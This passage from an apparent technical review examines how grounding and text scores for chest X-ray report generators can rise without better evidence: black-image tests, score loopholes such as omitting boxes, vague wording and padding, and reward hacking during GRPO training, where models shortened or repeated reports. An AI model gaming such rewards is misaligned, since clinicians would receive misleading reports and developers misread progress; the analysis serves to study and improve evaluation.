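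A baseline that any system would get makes up 64% of BrainDiff's score, the earlier report adds 26%, and the scans add 10%. The scans therefore account for about 28% of the score above the baseline, and the 10% figure does not mean that only a tenth of the statements depended on them. The split also depends on the order of the calculation, because the scans contribute more when the earlier report is withheld. The references favour the text, since a language model wrote them from the two radiologists' reports, one of which BrainDiff also receives.

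Patel and Liu had already trained BrainDiff to rely more on the scans. They penalized it when the correct report was not clearly more probable with the right earlier scan than with another patient's, and they withheld the earlier report in 30% of training steps. The scans' contribution was 0.0387, compared with 0.0263 in a version trained without these measures. But when they gave BrainDiff the two examinations in reverse order, the reported direction of change reversed in only 27.3% of cases.

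### Boxes and regions without visible evidence

Yang and colleagues tested systems that produce boxes or regions along with the text. They gave each system an entirely black image and compared the output with the system's average for 500 real X-rays. The disease categories in the table are those that a labelling program found to be present or uncertain in the report.

| System | Boxes or regions, real → black | Sentences, real → black | Disease categories, real → black |
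|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, grounded mode | 1.7 → 1 | 5.5 → 6 | 0.9 → 0 |
| CURE | 31.7 → 29 | 41.4 → 36 | 4.3 → 3 |
| ChEX | 87.0 → 87 | 6.7 → 6 | 2.9 → 1 |
| RGRG | 24.6 → 10 | 7.8 → 3 | 1.5 → 0 |
| RadCarve | 24.8 → 6 | 7.0 → 1 | 1.6 → 0 |

MAIRA-2 wrote a report of normal length, with a box, for an image that showed nothing. None of the report's sentences described any of the 12 disease categories as present or uncertain, so the box may have belonged to a finding outside those categories. CURE reported a new opacity in the lower left lung that might be pneumonia, and ChEX reported a mildly enlarged heart. RadCarve wrote only one sentence, which compared the image with an earlier study it had not received.

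The test used a single black image, which no hospital would ask for a report on. A system could invent findings for it and still rely on the image when given a real X-ray. But the result shows that these systems can produce fluent findings and valid coordinates without any evidence in the image, so a box does not prove that the model relied on the region it marks.

In a larger test, Yang and colleagues examined more directly whether systems need the image to give a correct location. They gave each system the names of the anatomical regions in 2,381 sets from 500 X-rays and asked it to locate them, first on the real image and then on a black one. A set counted as correct if every box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the reference. CURE's rate fell from 71.1% to 29.1%, about two fifths of its normal rate. ChEX barely changed, from 19.7% to 18.0%, whereas RGRG fell from 75.9% to 0.6% and RadCarve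 from 76.9% to 2.8%.

CURE and ChEX could presumably do this because hearts and lungs are in much the same place on most chest X-rays, and both systems had probably learned the usual positions. A small nodule has no usual position, so a correct box around one would be better evidence that the locator had used the image. It would still not show whether the generator had used the image to write the sentence.

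Yang and colleagues also tested RadCarve's text generator with control regions. For 86,011 passages about several regions, they calculated the probability of the reference text when the generator received the correct regions, and again when it received the same number of other regions from the same X-ray. With the correct regions, each token was about 2.7 times as probable on average, and the reference text was more probable for 99.9% of the passages.

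The text clearly depends on which regions the generator receives. But part of the effect could come from which region it is, regardless of what the image shows there. Features from the heart, for example, make words such as "cardiac silhouette" more likely than features from a lung do. Supplying the same region from another patient's X-ray would test for this, because it would change only what the image shows in that region.

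In the ARIVE experiments, the crops that Huang and colleagues added to the reasoning also improved its agreement with the final report, raising the F1 for matching disease labels from 0.728 to 0.894. But the experiments compared two differently trained models, so they cannot show whether a particular sentence depended on a particular crop. Replacing the crop during a run and letting the model continue would test that.

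No published study appears to have done the equivalent for the boxes that MAIRA-2 or its successors write: hide what is inside a box, hide an equal area elsewhere as a control, and measure the effect on the sentence. The calculation would be simple. For a sentence s that follows the text c, the effect of the region is

log p(s | control area hidden, c) − log p(s | box area hidden, c).

A result near zero would mean that hiding the box affected the sentence's probability no more than hiding another part of the image. Keeping the earlier sentences, c, fixed would prevent changes in them from affecting the result. But if c already mentions the finding, the sentence might remain probable for that reason alone, so the test would need a second run in which the system generates the whole report again from the edited image.

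The system that writes from the clinical history would score zero on every sentence, even if its boxes were accurate. A sentence could score high and still be false, for example if the system misread a shadow.

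## How grounding scores can rise without better evidence

RadFact's scores are ratios, so they can rise because a system gets more findings right or because fewer of its mistakes count. Some of the effects described here follow from the formulas alone, and others have appeared in real models' results. Even an honest developer who picks the model version with the best score may pick one that benefits from these effects.

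The invented case shows how scores can change because of the formulas. In the draft scored earlier, the effusion finding passes every check, the heart box is too large to pass the precision check, and the nodule finding is false. Each row below makes one change to that draft without using any new information from the X-ray.

| Change to the draft | Logical precision | Spatial precision | Spatial recall |
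|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Remove the nodule's box | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Remove the nodule's and the heart's boxes | 3/4 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Shrink the heart box slightly | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Replace the nodule sentence with "There is an abnormality in the chest" and box the heart | 4/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Add four more true statements about pneumothorax | 7/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Logical recall stays at 3/4 throughout, because the fracture is missing from every version.

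### Leaving out boxes

The grounding and spatial scores count only sentences that have boxes. Removing the box from the false nodule sentence takes it out of the denominator, so spatial precision rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though the sentence is still in the report. No recall score falls, because recall is computed over the reference sentences and the nodule sentence supports none of them.

Removing the box from a true sentence can lower spatial recall. Without a generated heart box, no part of the reference heart box lies within the evidence area. If the definition is read literally, the reference sentence fails and spatial recall falls to 1/3. A program that skipped such sentences would instead give 1/2.

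Removing a box is therefore likely to raise the score only if its sentence is probably false. A system might identify such sentences without the image, since the text-only verifier described earlier was fairly good at doing so. If MAIRA-2 had removed the boxes from all the sentences whose text failed on GR-Bench, its spatial precision would have risen from 33.5% to 68.8%, equal to its grounding precision. With spatial recall unchanged at 34.2%, spatial F1 would have risen from about 34% to 46% with no change to the text. This is an upper limit, because some sentences that fail still entail a reference sentence, and removing their boxes would lower recall. For example, "Large left pleural effusion" fails if the reference mentions only a left effusion, but it entails the reference sentence.

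The RadFact calculation comes from the formula, but Zhang and colleagues observed a related effect when they tested versions of MedGrounder on given phrases. Under their strictest score, a phrase is correct only if the predicted boxes match the reference boxes one to one, each with an IoU of at least 0.5. A phrase without reference boxes is correct if the model draws none.

One version, trained on MS-CXR without first learning from anatomical regions, scored 41.3% on the strict test on PadChest-GR. It drew no box for 99.9% of the phrases that have no reference box, and these phrases make up about 41% of the test set, so they account for nearly all of its score. On a more lenient test, which counts a box as correct if its centre falls inside the reference region, its F1 was 2.9%. Another version reached 39.0% on the lenient test but only 6.3% on the strict one, because it drew a box for every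 phrase. The first version therefore scored higher on the strict test even though it could hardly locate anything.

Zhang and colleagues also report separate results for phrases with no box, one box and several boxes, which exposes the problem with little extra work. This is not enough for generated reports, because each system writes its own sentences. An evaluator could count a missing box as a failure whenever a sentence describes a finding with a definite location. The nodule would then stay in the denominator, and spatial precision would remain 1/3. But a false sentence has no counterpart in the reference to show whether it needed a box. A language model would have to infer this from the wording, and it would sometimes be wrong about diffuse findings.

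Counting boxes instead of sentences does not solve this. For RadSight, Liu and colleagues match predicted boxes with reference boxes and count unmatched boxes on either side as errors. This penalizes a system for omitting the heart box, but omitting the nodule's box removes a false positive, so precision still rises.

### Reporting fewer or easier findings

Grounding precision leaves out sentences with false text, so it depends on which findings a system describes correctly. MedGrounder's rates on MS-CXR are 100% for phrases about an enlarged heart and 16.7% for phrases about lung opacity, which would average 58% if there were equal numbers of each. If the report generator stopped mentioning opacities, the average would rise to 100% even though the locator hadn't changed. These figures use the strict matching rule instead of RadFact's, but the arithmetic is the same.

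Something similar happened with the variant of MAIRA-2 that Bannur and colleagues trained without ordinary reports. Here is the fuller comparison on GR-Bench, in per cent:

| Score | With ordinary reports | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Logical precision | 73.5 | 68.9 |
| Logical recall | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Mean F1 over 14 disease labels | 40.9 | 19.6 |
| Grounding precision | 68.2 | 74.3 |
| Grounding recall | 92.2 | 92.5 |
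| IoU of boxes added to given sentences | 60.7 | 58.4 |

For the last row, both models received the reference sentences and only had to add boxes. The model trained without ordinary reports was, if anything, slightly worse at this. So its higher grounding precision, if not due to chance, probably came from which sentences were counted. The F1 over the disease labels fell by half, which suggests the model missed many of the less common findings. The findings it still described correctly may have been the easiest to box, such as an enlarged heart, but only a breakdown by finding could confirm that.

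A larger version of MAIRA-2, with 13 billion parameters, had an F1 of 45.9% over the disease labels and a spatial precision of 35.0%, compared with a spatial precision of 32.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model. It also placed boxes slightly better when given the sentences. Its grounding precision was 68.8%, only 0.6 points higher than the smaller model's. Many of these differences are within the margin of error, but the larger model seems to have been better, and its grounding precision hardly rose, whereas a worse model's rose by six points.

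Writing less can also raise logical precision, because RadFact penalizes true findings that the reference omits. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) also notes this limitation. Suppose the reference confirms eight of ten generated sentences, and one of the other two is true but absent from the reference. Deleting that true sentence raises precision from 8/10 to 8/9 and leaves recall unchanged. Tuning a system on this score could therefore train it to omit visible findings that radiologists do not usually mention.

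Giving every system the same sentences to box, as in the last row of the table, removes the effect of selection. But these sentences all come from the reference report, so the test doesn't measure how systems box false statements. Averaging grounding precision over findings with fixed weights prevents a system from gaining by dropping opacities, but it lets a few cases of rare findings strongly affect the score. To identify true findings missing from the reference, a radiologist would have to check the rejected sentences against the image, which takes time.

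### Changing the size of the boxes

Under the 50% rule, a tiny box anywhere inside the reference box passes the check for precision, because all of it lies within the evidence, and a box around the entire image passes the check for recall, whatever the finding.

Requiring the same pair of boxes to pass both checks is stricter, but still fairly loose. Let G be the area of the generated box, R the area of the reference box and I the area they share. Passing both checks means that G ≤ 2I and R ≤ 2I, so

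IoU = I / (G + R − I) ≥ I / (2I + 2I − I) = 1/3.

Two boxes of equal size reach exactly this minimum when one is shifted from the other by half its width. A generated box that passes both checks must also have between half and twice the area of the reference box.

RadFact averages precision and recall separately, so no single finding has to pass both checks. A system that drew tiny boxes for half its findings and enormous ones for the rest would get 50% for precision, recall and grounding F1, even though none of its boxes fit well. MAIRA-2's scores on GR-Bench rule out anything so extreme. If its grounding precision and recall covered the same findings, between 59.4% (68.8 + 90.6 − 100) and 68.8% of them would pass both checks. These limits are approximate because the two scores cover somewhat different sentences.

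Repeating a sentence can raise both precision and recall. Suppose a draft states five times that the heart is enlarged, four times with a tiny box inside the heart and once with a box around the whole image. The four sentences with tiny boxes pass the precision check. RadFact merges the boxes of all the sentences the language model cites as evidence, so if the model cites all five, the reference sentence passes the recall check. Any reader would notice the repetition, but it would not show in an average over a thousand reports.

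#### Fitting the boxes to a dataset's habits

MAIRA-2's high grounding recall and lower grounding precision on GR-Bench pointed to boxes that were too large. In the test where the sentences were given, its boxes covered 84.1% of the reference area, and 68.7% of the area it marked was correct, which implies that it marked about 22% more area than the annotators did. This moderate excess suggests that many of the failed boxes were only somewhat too large, though an average cannot show how the sizes were distributed.

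If so, shrinking every box by a fixed amount might raise precision with little loss of recall. In the invented case, the reference heart box fills 40% of the generated one. Shortening each side of the generated box by 11% raises this to just over 50%, if the reference box still fits inside. The sentence then passes, and spatial precision rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The smaller box is a little more useful to a reader. But a developer could choose the 11% by comparing average box sizes, and the same adjustment could lower scores on a dataset whose annotators draw larger boxes.

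Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect from post-processing. Merging MedGrounder's overlapping boxes raised its strict score on PadChest-GR from 57.9% to 62.9%, but the F1 for box centres fell from 75.6% to 74.5% and the mean IoU from 48.5% to 47.3%. Merging uses no new information from the image, and the boxes were no better placed. The higher score still has some value, because merging spares the reader some redundant boxes.

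A sound evaluation would require each finding to pass both 50% checks and would report the average size of the generated boxes relative to the reference boxes. But stricter rules penalize differences in drawing style. Requiring an IoU of 0.5 would fail almost half of the second radiologist's boxes in PadChest-GR. The two 50% checks are more lenient, since any two boxes with an IoU of 0.5 or more pass both.

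### Vague sentences

A specific statement entails a general one, but not the other way round. The reference report in the invented case entails "There is an abnormality in the chest" because it describes three abnormalities. Replacing the false nodule with this sentence raises logical precision from 3/4 to 4/4. Vague wording also makes the spatial check easier to pass. The evidence for this sentence can include the effusion, the heart and the fracture, so a box inside any of their reference boxes would pass.

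Being vague about a true finding usually lowers recall. If the draft has "Pleural effusion" instead of "Small left pleural effusion", the sentence still counts as correct, but it no longer entails the reference sentence, and logical recall falls from 3/4 to 2/4. Bannur and colleagues reproduce a GR-Bench case with the same problem. MAIRA-2 described an uncoiled aorta with calcification, while the reference placed the calcification in the aortic knob, the upper bend of the aorta. MAIRA-2's sentence counted as correct but did not entail the reference sentence about the knob, although the model had drawn a separate box around the knob. The report also missed two findings altogether. Its logical precision was 100% and its logical recall was 75%.

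Leaving out an uncertain detail can raise a draft's expected F1. Suppose a detail, such as the size of an effusion, has probability q of being right. If the draft includes it, the generated sentence and the reference sentence each pass with probability q. If the draft leaves it out, the generated sentence always passes and the reference sentence always fails. When precision and recall are about equal and the reports have about the same length, a small change in F1 is close to the average of the changes in precision and recall, so leaving out the detail raises the expected F1 if q is below one half.

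A careful radiologist might also leave out a detail that is probably wrong. But "Pleural effusion" and "There is an abnormality in the chest" count equally toward precision, although the second is almost useless to a doctor. The correction system that Mahmood and colleagues built produced vague text like this, but they did not score it with RadFact, so we don't know how much vagueness raises a real system's RadFact score.

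An evaluator could require entailment in both directions before counting a sentence as correct. That would close the loophole, but it would also reject a draft that adds a correct detail the radiologist left out. Grading location, severity and other details separately, as RadMatch does, is less strict, but it requires a language model to make more decisions, each of which can be wrong.

### Padding with normal statements

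If the reference confirms a of n generated sentences, adding k more confirmed sentences changes logical precision from a/n to

(a + k) / (n + k).

Adding statements that the reference entails always raises precision if the draft contains a false finding. In the invented case, "No pneumothorax" in the reference also entails "No left pneumothorax", "No right pneumothorax", "No large pneumothorax" and "No tension pneumothorax". Adding all four to the draft raises precision from 3/4 to 7/8, although the draft still has one false finding and one omission.

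The extra sentences don't all have to be right, because they raise expected precision whenever each one's probability p of being confirmed is greater than a/n, the precision without them. MAIRA-2's ordinary reports on MIMIC-CXR had a precision of 52.9%, so adding a stock sentence that the reference confirms 60% of the time would raise their expected precision. Recall cannot fall when a draft gets longer, so F1 would rise too.

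This effect follows from the formula, but there seems to be no published case of a system that learned to pad its reports. Padding also works only with statements of normal findings that the radiologist made or implied. Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025) note in *Comprehensive language–image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* that CT reports often don't list the abnormalities a patient does not have, so a list of random denials would score badly against many CT reference reports.

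Wald and colleagues evaluate generated CT reports with two versions of RadFact, RadFact-CT (+/−) and RadFact-CT (+), which have instructions and examples written for CT. In preparing their training data, they also had a language model label each report sentence as positive, meaning that it describes an abnormality, or negative. The names suggest that RadFact-CT (+) scores only the positive findings. In the invented case, scoring only positive findings would give 2/3 for both precision and recall, and adding statements that there is no pneumothorax would not change either value.

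Scoring only positive findings has several costs:

- A false "No pneumothorax" counts only as an omission, the same as if the draft had not mentioned pneumothorax. A true one earns nothing, even if the doctor ordered the X-ray to rule a pneumothorax out.
- If both the reference and the draft describe a normal chest, precision and recall are both 0/0. The evaluator has to decide how to count such studies, and they can be common.
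- A draft can still be padded with positive statements. "Pleural effusion" and "Fluid on the left" both follow from the reference, and adding them raises the positive-only precision from 2/3 to 4/5.

Counting errors per report avoids the last problem, because padding doesn't change the number of false findings. However, longer reports on complicated cases will tend to look worse.

### Boxes in the usual place

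Many findings occur in predictable places, so a locator could place a box over the heart for "Enlarged heart" and at the base of the left lung for "Left pleural effusion" without using the image. This could raise grounding scores, depending on how many of these boxes pass.

Two square boxes of the same size still share half their area if one is shifted by 29% of its width both horizontally and vertically. According to Zhang and colleagues, the boxes for an enlarged heart in the MS-CXR training data cover 17.2% of the image on average. If they were square, a fixed box could be off by 12% of the image width in both directions and still pass. In the earlier nodule example, where the box is 8% of the image wide and high, the margin would be only 2.3% of the image width.

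With these margins, I estimate roughly that a fixed box of the right size would pass about 80% of the time for the heart, if the heart's position varied with a standard deviation of 10% of the image width in each direction. For nodules spread evenly over lungs that fill 40% of the image, a fixed box would pass about 1% of the time. That would rise to about 5% if the sentence named the right upper lung and that part filled 8% of the image. The figures for the heart's movement and the lungs' area are guesses, and real boxes vary in size, but the contrast between the two findings would remain under quite different guesses.

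Zhang and colleagues also found that the average centre of the heart boxes differed by only 1.5% of the image size between MS-CXR and PadChest-GR. An average heart box from one dataset would therefore be centred near the right place in the other. For pleural effusions, the difference was 8.6%.

#### Published comparisons

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) studied saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which pixels influenced a classifier. To measure how well typical positions alone would score, they averaged all the annotated regions in the training and validation data and used that same map as a baseline for every test image. Their score, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), measures how well a map ranks pixels inside the annotated region above those outside it, with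 1 being a perfect score.

| Finding | Average map, no image | Best of eight saliency methods | Network trained to locate the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (boxes) | 0.465 | 0.519 | 0.596 |
| Pneumothorax (outlines) | 0.142 | 0.224 | 0.404 |

For pneumonia, an average map that ignored the patient's X-ray reached 78% of the trained network's score and beat seven of the eight saliency methods. For pneumothorax, it reached only 35% of the network's score. The pneumonia network scored higher than its pneumothorax counterpart (0.596 versus 0.404), but it achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement over the average map (24% versus 31%).

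A search for such a baseline in grounded reporting or phrase grounding found none. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who pre-trained MedGrounder on anatomical boxes. For each finding in the MS-CXR training data, they calculated the IoU between the radiologist's box and the closest anatomical box on the same image.

| Finding | IoU with the closest anatomical box (%) | MedGrounder's mean IoU (%) |
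|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 61.5 | 78.3 |
| Atelectasis | 55.7 | 51.0 |
| Pneumonia | 51.3 | 46.8 |
| Oedema | 49.0 | 41.6 |
| Pneumothorax | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Consolidation | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| Pleural effusion | 41.9 | 51.4 |
| Lung opacity | 35.0 | 34.4 |

For five of the eight findings, MedGrounder's boxes matched the radiologists' no better than the closest anatomical box did. The comparison favours the anatomical boxes because choosing the closest one requires knowing the answer. The two columns also come from different parts of the dataset. Still, a sentence such as "opacity in the left lower lung" names the region, so a program that could find the parts of the chest but not recognize any disease might get a respectable score on many of these phrases. In the black-image test by Yang and colleagues, CURE sometimes placed boxes acceptably even though the image showed no anatomy.

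The simplest remedy is to publish the score an average box would get alongside every grounding score, calculated separately for each finding and each side of the body. This takes little computing time but needs enough examples of each finding, which existing datasets often lack. PadChest-GR, for example, has only eight pneumothorax boxes, too few for a meaningful average. Evaluators could also report results separately for nodules and other findings that have no usual place, but these results would also be based on few examples.

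A more demanding test hides part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues compared the effect of covering the radiologist's box with that of covering its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The mirrored box has the same size, height and distance from the midline, so it is a much fairer control than a random patch. They mirrored the box directly in 322 of 452 cases. In another 119, the mirrored box overlapped the original, as it would for the heart, so they moved it to the nearest free position. Systems that ignored the image scored zero on every finding, however predictable its location. The test requires extra model runs for every finding, and it works poorly when both sides are abnormal, because the control then covers the same disease. Lotfinia and colleagues used it on answers to yes-or-no questions, so applying it to a grounded report would also require measuring how each sentence's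 probability changes.

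## Grounding as a training reward

A flawed score can mislead people who compare systems. If developers use it as a training reward, it can also change the systems, because training makes any behaviour that raises the score more likely. A model can learn to leave out boxes that might be wrong, or to repeat true sentences, even if nobody intended it to.

The four grounding rewards discussed below all rely on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each image and instruction, the model writes several different outputs, here four or eight. A program gives each output a reward, and GRPO converts the rewards R₁ … Rₙ into advantages:

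Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty helps keep the model close to its starting point.

Only reward differences within the group matter. If three outputs get 0.50 and a fourth gets 0.51, the advantages are −0.58 for the three and +1.73 for the fourth, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. When the outputs are otherwise tied, a flaw that changes a reward by 0.01 can affect training as strongly as a real difference in quality.

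Training also gives a model many chances to come across a flaw in the reward. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an updated version of the chest X-ray model RadVLM for 300 steps, with 512 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt, or about 1.2 million scored outputs for one reward. A score that agrees with radiologists on ordinary reports may not do so during training, which can produce reports quite unlike those used to measure the agreement.

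### What text rewards have done to reports

Gundersen and colleagues compared four text rewards on the same model. RadGraph F1 measures how well two reports agree in their medical terms and the relations between those terms. RadCliQ combines RadGraph F1 with BERTScore and a comparison of disease labels. GLEU is a word-overlap score. The table's pooled disease F1 counts all 14 labels together, so common diseases dominate it. The mean F1 gives each label equal weight.

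| Reward | RadGraph F1 | Pooled disease F1 | Mean disease F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 209 |

When RadGraph F1 was the reward, the model's reports shrank to less than half their length, and every score except RadGraph F1 got worse. Gundersen and colleagues see strong signs of reward hacking, or gaming the reward. Even RadGraph F1 rose only slightly, and the other three rewards raised it more. One possible reason is that the reward was the "complete" version of RadGraph F1, whereas the published results use the "partial" version.

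The reports were shorter than the F1 formula alone would suggest. Adding an item raises the expected F1 if the probability that the reference confirms the item is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of about 0.2, that threshold is only 10%, so longer reports should have scored well. Developers therefore have to watch report length and some scores outside the reward, as well as reading the formula.

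RadCliQ includes RadGraph F1 but did not cause the same collapse, perhaps because very short reports score poorly on its other components. GREEN, which was not part of the RadCliQ reward, rose from 29.1 to 32.7. According to Gundersen and colleagues, GREEN tends to reward longer reports, but the reports here became shorter, so length cannot explain the rise.

The same reward had a less even effect on Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model without RadVLM's training on chest X-rays. Its RadGraph F1 rose from 10.8 to 22.5, higher than RadVLM's 19.0 before reinforcement learning. Its pooled disease F1 rose from 35.3 to 47.4, but the mean over the 14 labels rose only from 20.4 to 22.3, far below RadVLM's 30.5. The model had evidently learned to write like a radiologist and report the common findings, but had learned very little about the rarer ones. This weakness would not have been visible from RadCliQ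 alone, on which the retrained Qwen3-VL scored better than RadVLM did before reinforcement learning.

Rewards can also make reports too long. In CheXalign, Hein and colleagues used GREEN to decide which of two reports a model should learn to prefer. Corbière and colleagues write that GREEN rewarded reports up to 2.5 times longer, and that most of the added length was repetition. GREEN counts matched findings and significant errors. If it counts a repeated finding as another match, repetition makes errors lower the score less, as padding does with RadFact's logical precision.

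Corbière and colleagues point out that a model trained to minimize RadMatch's error count would gain nothing from padding its reports. But it could output the normal-patient template, which had only slightly more errors than MAIRA-2's reports.

### Rewarding overlap with the reference boxes

Box overlap seems a safer reward because a program can calculate it without a language model's judgement. None of the four studies below reports a model gaming its box reward, so the shortcuts described here are deduced from the reward formulas, except where results also suggest one. None of the rewards scores a complete grounded report, in which a false sentence can have its own box.

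For RadVLM, Gundersen and colleagues compare the predicted boxes with the reference boxes and pair them one to one so as to get the best total match. Each pair contributes its IoU, and unpaired boxes on either side count as errors. With P predicted boxes, K reference boxes and a total IoU of S over the pairs, the description amounts to

R = 2S / (P + K).

If there is one reference box, a single predicted box with an IoU of 0.6 earns a reward of 0.6. Adding a useless second box lowers the reward to 0.4, so the model can't gain by covering the image with boxes. Partial credit also helps at the start of training, when few boxes would pass a fixed threshold.

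The results below are mean average precision, in per cent. A box counts as correct only if its IoU with a reference box exceeds 0.5.

| Model | Parts of the chest | Abnormalities | MS-CXR phrases | PadChest-GR phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.1 | 5.1 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL with the overlap reward | 79.0 | 36.0 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| RadVLM | 82.1 | 44.2 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| RadVLM with the overlap reward | 84.5 | 45.9 | 87.9 | 63.0 |

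The reward clearly teaches a model to place boxes where annotators would. But as the earlier comparison with anatomical boxes suggests, a model could get part of this reward without reading the individual X-ray, just by boxing the usual position of the part of the chest named in the phrase. The scores don't show how much the trained models depend on these usual positions, but running the models on a black image would.

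The formula can also reward an extra box when the finding's location is uncertain. Suppose the finding must be in one of two places, and a box in the right place has an IoU of u. If the likelier place is correct with probability q, a single box there scores qu on average. Boxes in both places always score 2u/3, so two boxes score higher on average when q is below two thirds. The radiologist would then have to rule out the extra box, which the output would not mark as a guess.

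Gundersen and colleagues trained separate models for locating findings and for writing reports, so the overlap reward could not affect which findings RadVLM reported. They also tried versions that write out their reasoning before answering. The reward covered only the final answer, and the reasoning version of RadVLM did worse than the version that answers directly on three of the four tests. The main results for boxes compare models trained with and without the reward, so they do not test the shape of the reward or its protection against extra boxes.

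### Comparing the crop with the phrase

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *MedGround-R1*, added a check on what the box contains. They trained Qwen2.5-VL to locate a given phrase with one box, using the sum of three rewards:

R = R_format + R_spatial + R_semantic.

R_format is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_spatial is 1 if the box's IoU with the reference box is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. R_semantic uses MedCLIP, a medical counterpart of the CLIP model described earlier, to measure the similarity between the phrase and the image cropped to the box.

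The similarity has the most influence when the model has not found the right place. Suppose all four boxes in a group miss, with similarities of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.25. The spatial rewards are all zero, so a small difference in similarity gives the last box an advantage of +1.6. Xu and colleagues intended something like this, because a box in the wrong place may still contain the right kind of abnormality, and they wanted it to rank above a box that contains nothing relevant.

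But a crop can resemble a phrase for reasons other than showing the finding. It might include a tube that often accompanies the finding, or look more like the images that MedCLIP associates with such phrases. The model would then earn reward for finding such crops. The spatial reward limits this, since a box that passes outranks one that fails unless the failing box's similarity is higher by 1 or more. Among boxes that pass, though, only similarity counts, so a box with an IoU of 0.55 can outrank one with an IoU of 0.90.

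Xu and colleagues removed each reward in turn and measured the mean IoU on MS-CXR:

| Rewards used | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|
| All three | 79.02 |
| Without the similarity reward | 72.14 |
| Without the format reward | 61.22 |
| Without the spatial reward | 2.66 |

The similarity reward appears to help as long as it is used with the spatial reward, although the comparison has no error margins. Without the spatial reward, the boxes had almost nothing to do with the findings. A box around the whole image would very probably have scored higher, since its IoU with an average enlarged heart would be about 17%. We would expect this result if the model had learned to raise the MedCLIP similarity instead of locating the finding. Xu and colleagues don't describe it as gaming, and confirming it would require showing that the similarity rose while the IoU fell.

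Developers want such rewards partly because, in these experiments, the model kept improving with longer training. When the same model learned to reproduce the reference coordinates as text, its mean IoU fell from 68.65% after 1,000 training steps to 56.26% after 3,000, which Xu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With rewards, it rose from 64.25% to 70.58% over the same period, and to 77.58% after 5,000 steps. It reached its final value of 79.02% with a prompt that asks the model to write the coordinates of each region it mentions in its reasoning. None of the rewards checks whether those coordinates are right.

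Every training phrase came with a reference box. None described a nodule that was absent from the image, so nothing in training taught the model to return no box.

### When an extra box costs nothing

Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MedMO*, do provide for images without a true box. MedMO is a model for many kinds of medical image, from X-rays to microscope pictures. Its box reward starts by pairing predicted boxes with true ones and gives each pair a quality score

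s = [5(1 − d) + (GIoU + 1)] / 7,

where d is the sum of the differences between the four coordinates, divided by twice the image diagonal. With K true boxes, the reward is

R = (sum of s over the pairs) / K − penalties for missing and extra boxes,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The main text squares the result, while the appendix does not. Both penalties are zero by default. If there is no true box, the reward is 0.5, with no condition on what the model has drawn.

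| What the image shows | What the model draws | Reward (default settings, not squared) |
|---|---|---|
| One nodule | One exact box | 1 |
| One nodule | One exact box and four boxes elsewhere | 1 |
| One nodule | No box | 0 |
| No abnormality | No box | 0.5 |
| No abnormality | A box for a nodule | 0.5 |

Every output for an image without a finding gets a reward of 0.5, so a box for a nodule that isn't there earns as much as no box. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group mean, so the model learns nothing about boxes from these images. From images with a finding, it learns that drawing a box earns something and drawing none earns zero. It should therefore draw a box whenever there is any chance of a finding. A separate reward for correct labels may discourage the word "nodule", but it does not penalize the false box.

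The default settings also let the model hedge by adding extra boxes, because only paired boxes count. Deria and colleagues include another penalty, called "soft overlap" in one place and "soft overlong" in another. If it applies to output length, as the second name suggests, it would stop very long lists of boxes but not a few extra ones.

A different value for images without a finding would change the incentive. Suppose that no box earned 1 on such an image and any box earned 0. If the finding is present with probability q and a box would earn u when it is, drawing the box earns qu on average and leaving it out earns 1 − q. The model should then draw a box only if

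q > 1 / (1 + u).

For u = 0.5, the finding has to be at least two thirds likely to justify a box. A box would then be some evidence that the finding exists, which it isn't under MedMO's rule. But the developer would need training examples of absent findings, and the model would leave real but uncertain findings unmarked.

The quality score also gives substantial credit to boxes in the wrong place. For example, a true nodule with the coordinates used earlier spans 22% to 30% of the image's width and 18% to 26% of its height. A box of the same size placed lower by 42% of the image height doesn't touch the nodule. On a square image it still scores 0.55, or 0.30 after squaring, because the coordinate differences are small compared with the image diagonal.

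The appendix, however, takes the size of the image from the outermost coordinates of the true boxes. If this is meant literally, the penalty for a miss would depend on where in the chest the finding is. The same miss would score only 0.05 for this nodule, because it is near the top left corner, where both coordinates are small. For a nodule between 70% and 78% of the width and 66% and 74% of the height, a miss by the same distance upwards would score 0.48.

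During reinforcement learning, MedMO's average box reward rose from nearly zero to about 0.45 within the first 100 steps. The mean IoU on test data rose much less:

| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| CT lesions (DeepLesion) | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| Bacteria under the microscope | 54.6% | 55.0% |

Much of the early rise in reward may come from learning the output format, and a reward of 0.45 does not prove that the boxes overlap the findings. On chest X-rays, the IoU after training was also lower than the 16.4% that Deria and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL, the model from which they built MedMO. They take the gains to confirm that the box reward works, but this training stage also included other rewards, and they did not test the 0.5 rule or the penalties separately.

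### Rewarding a second look

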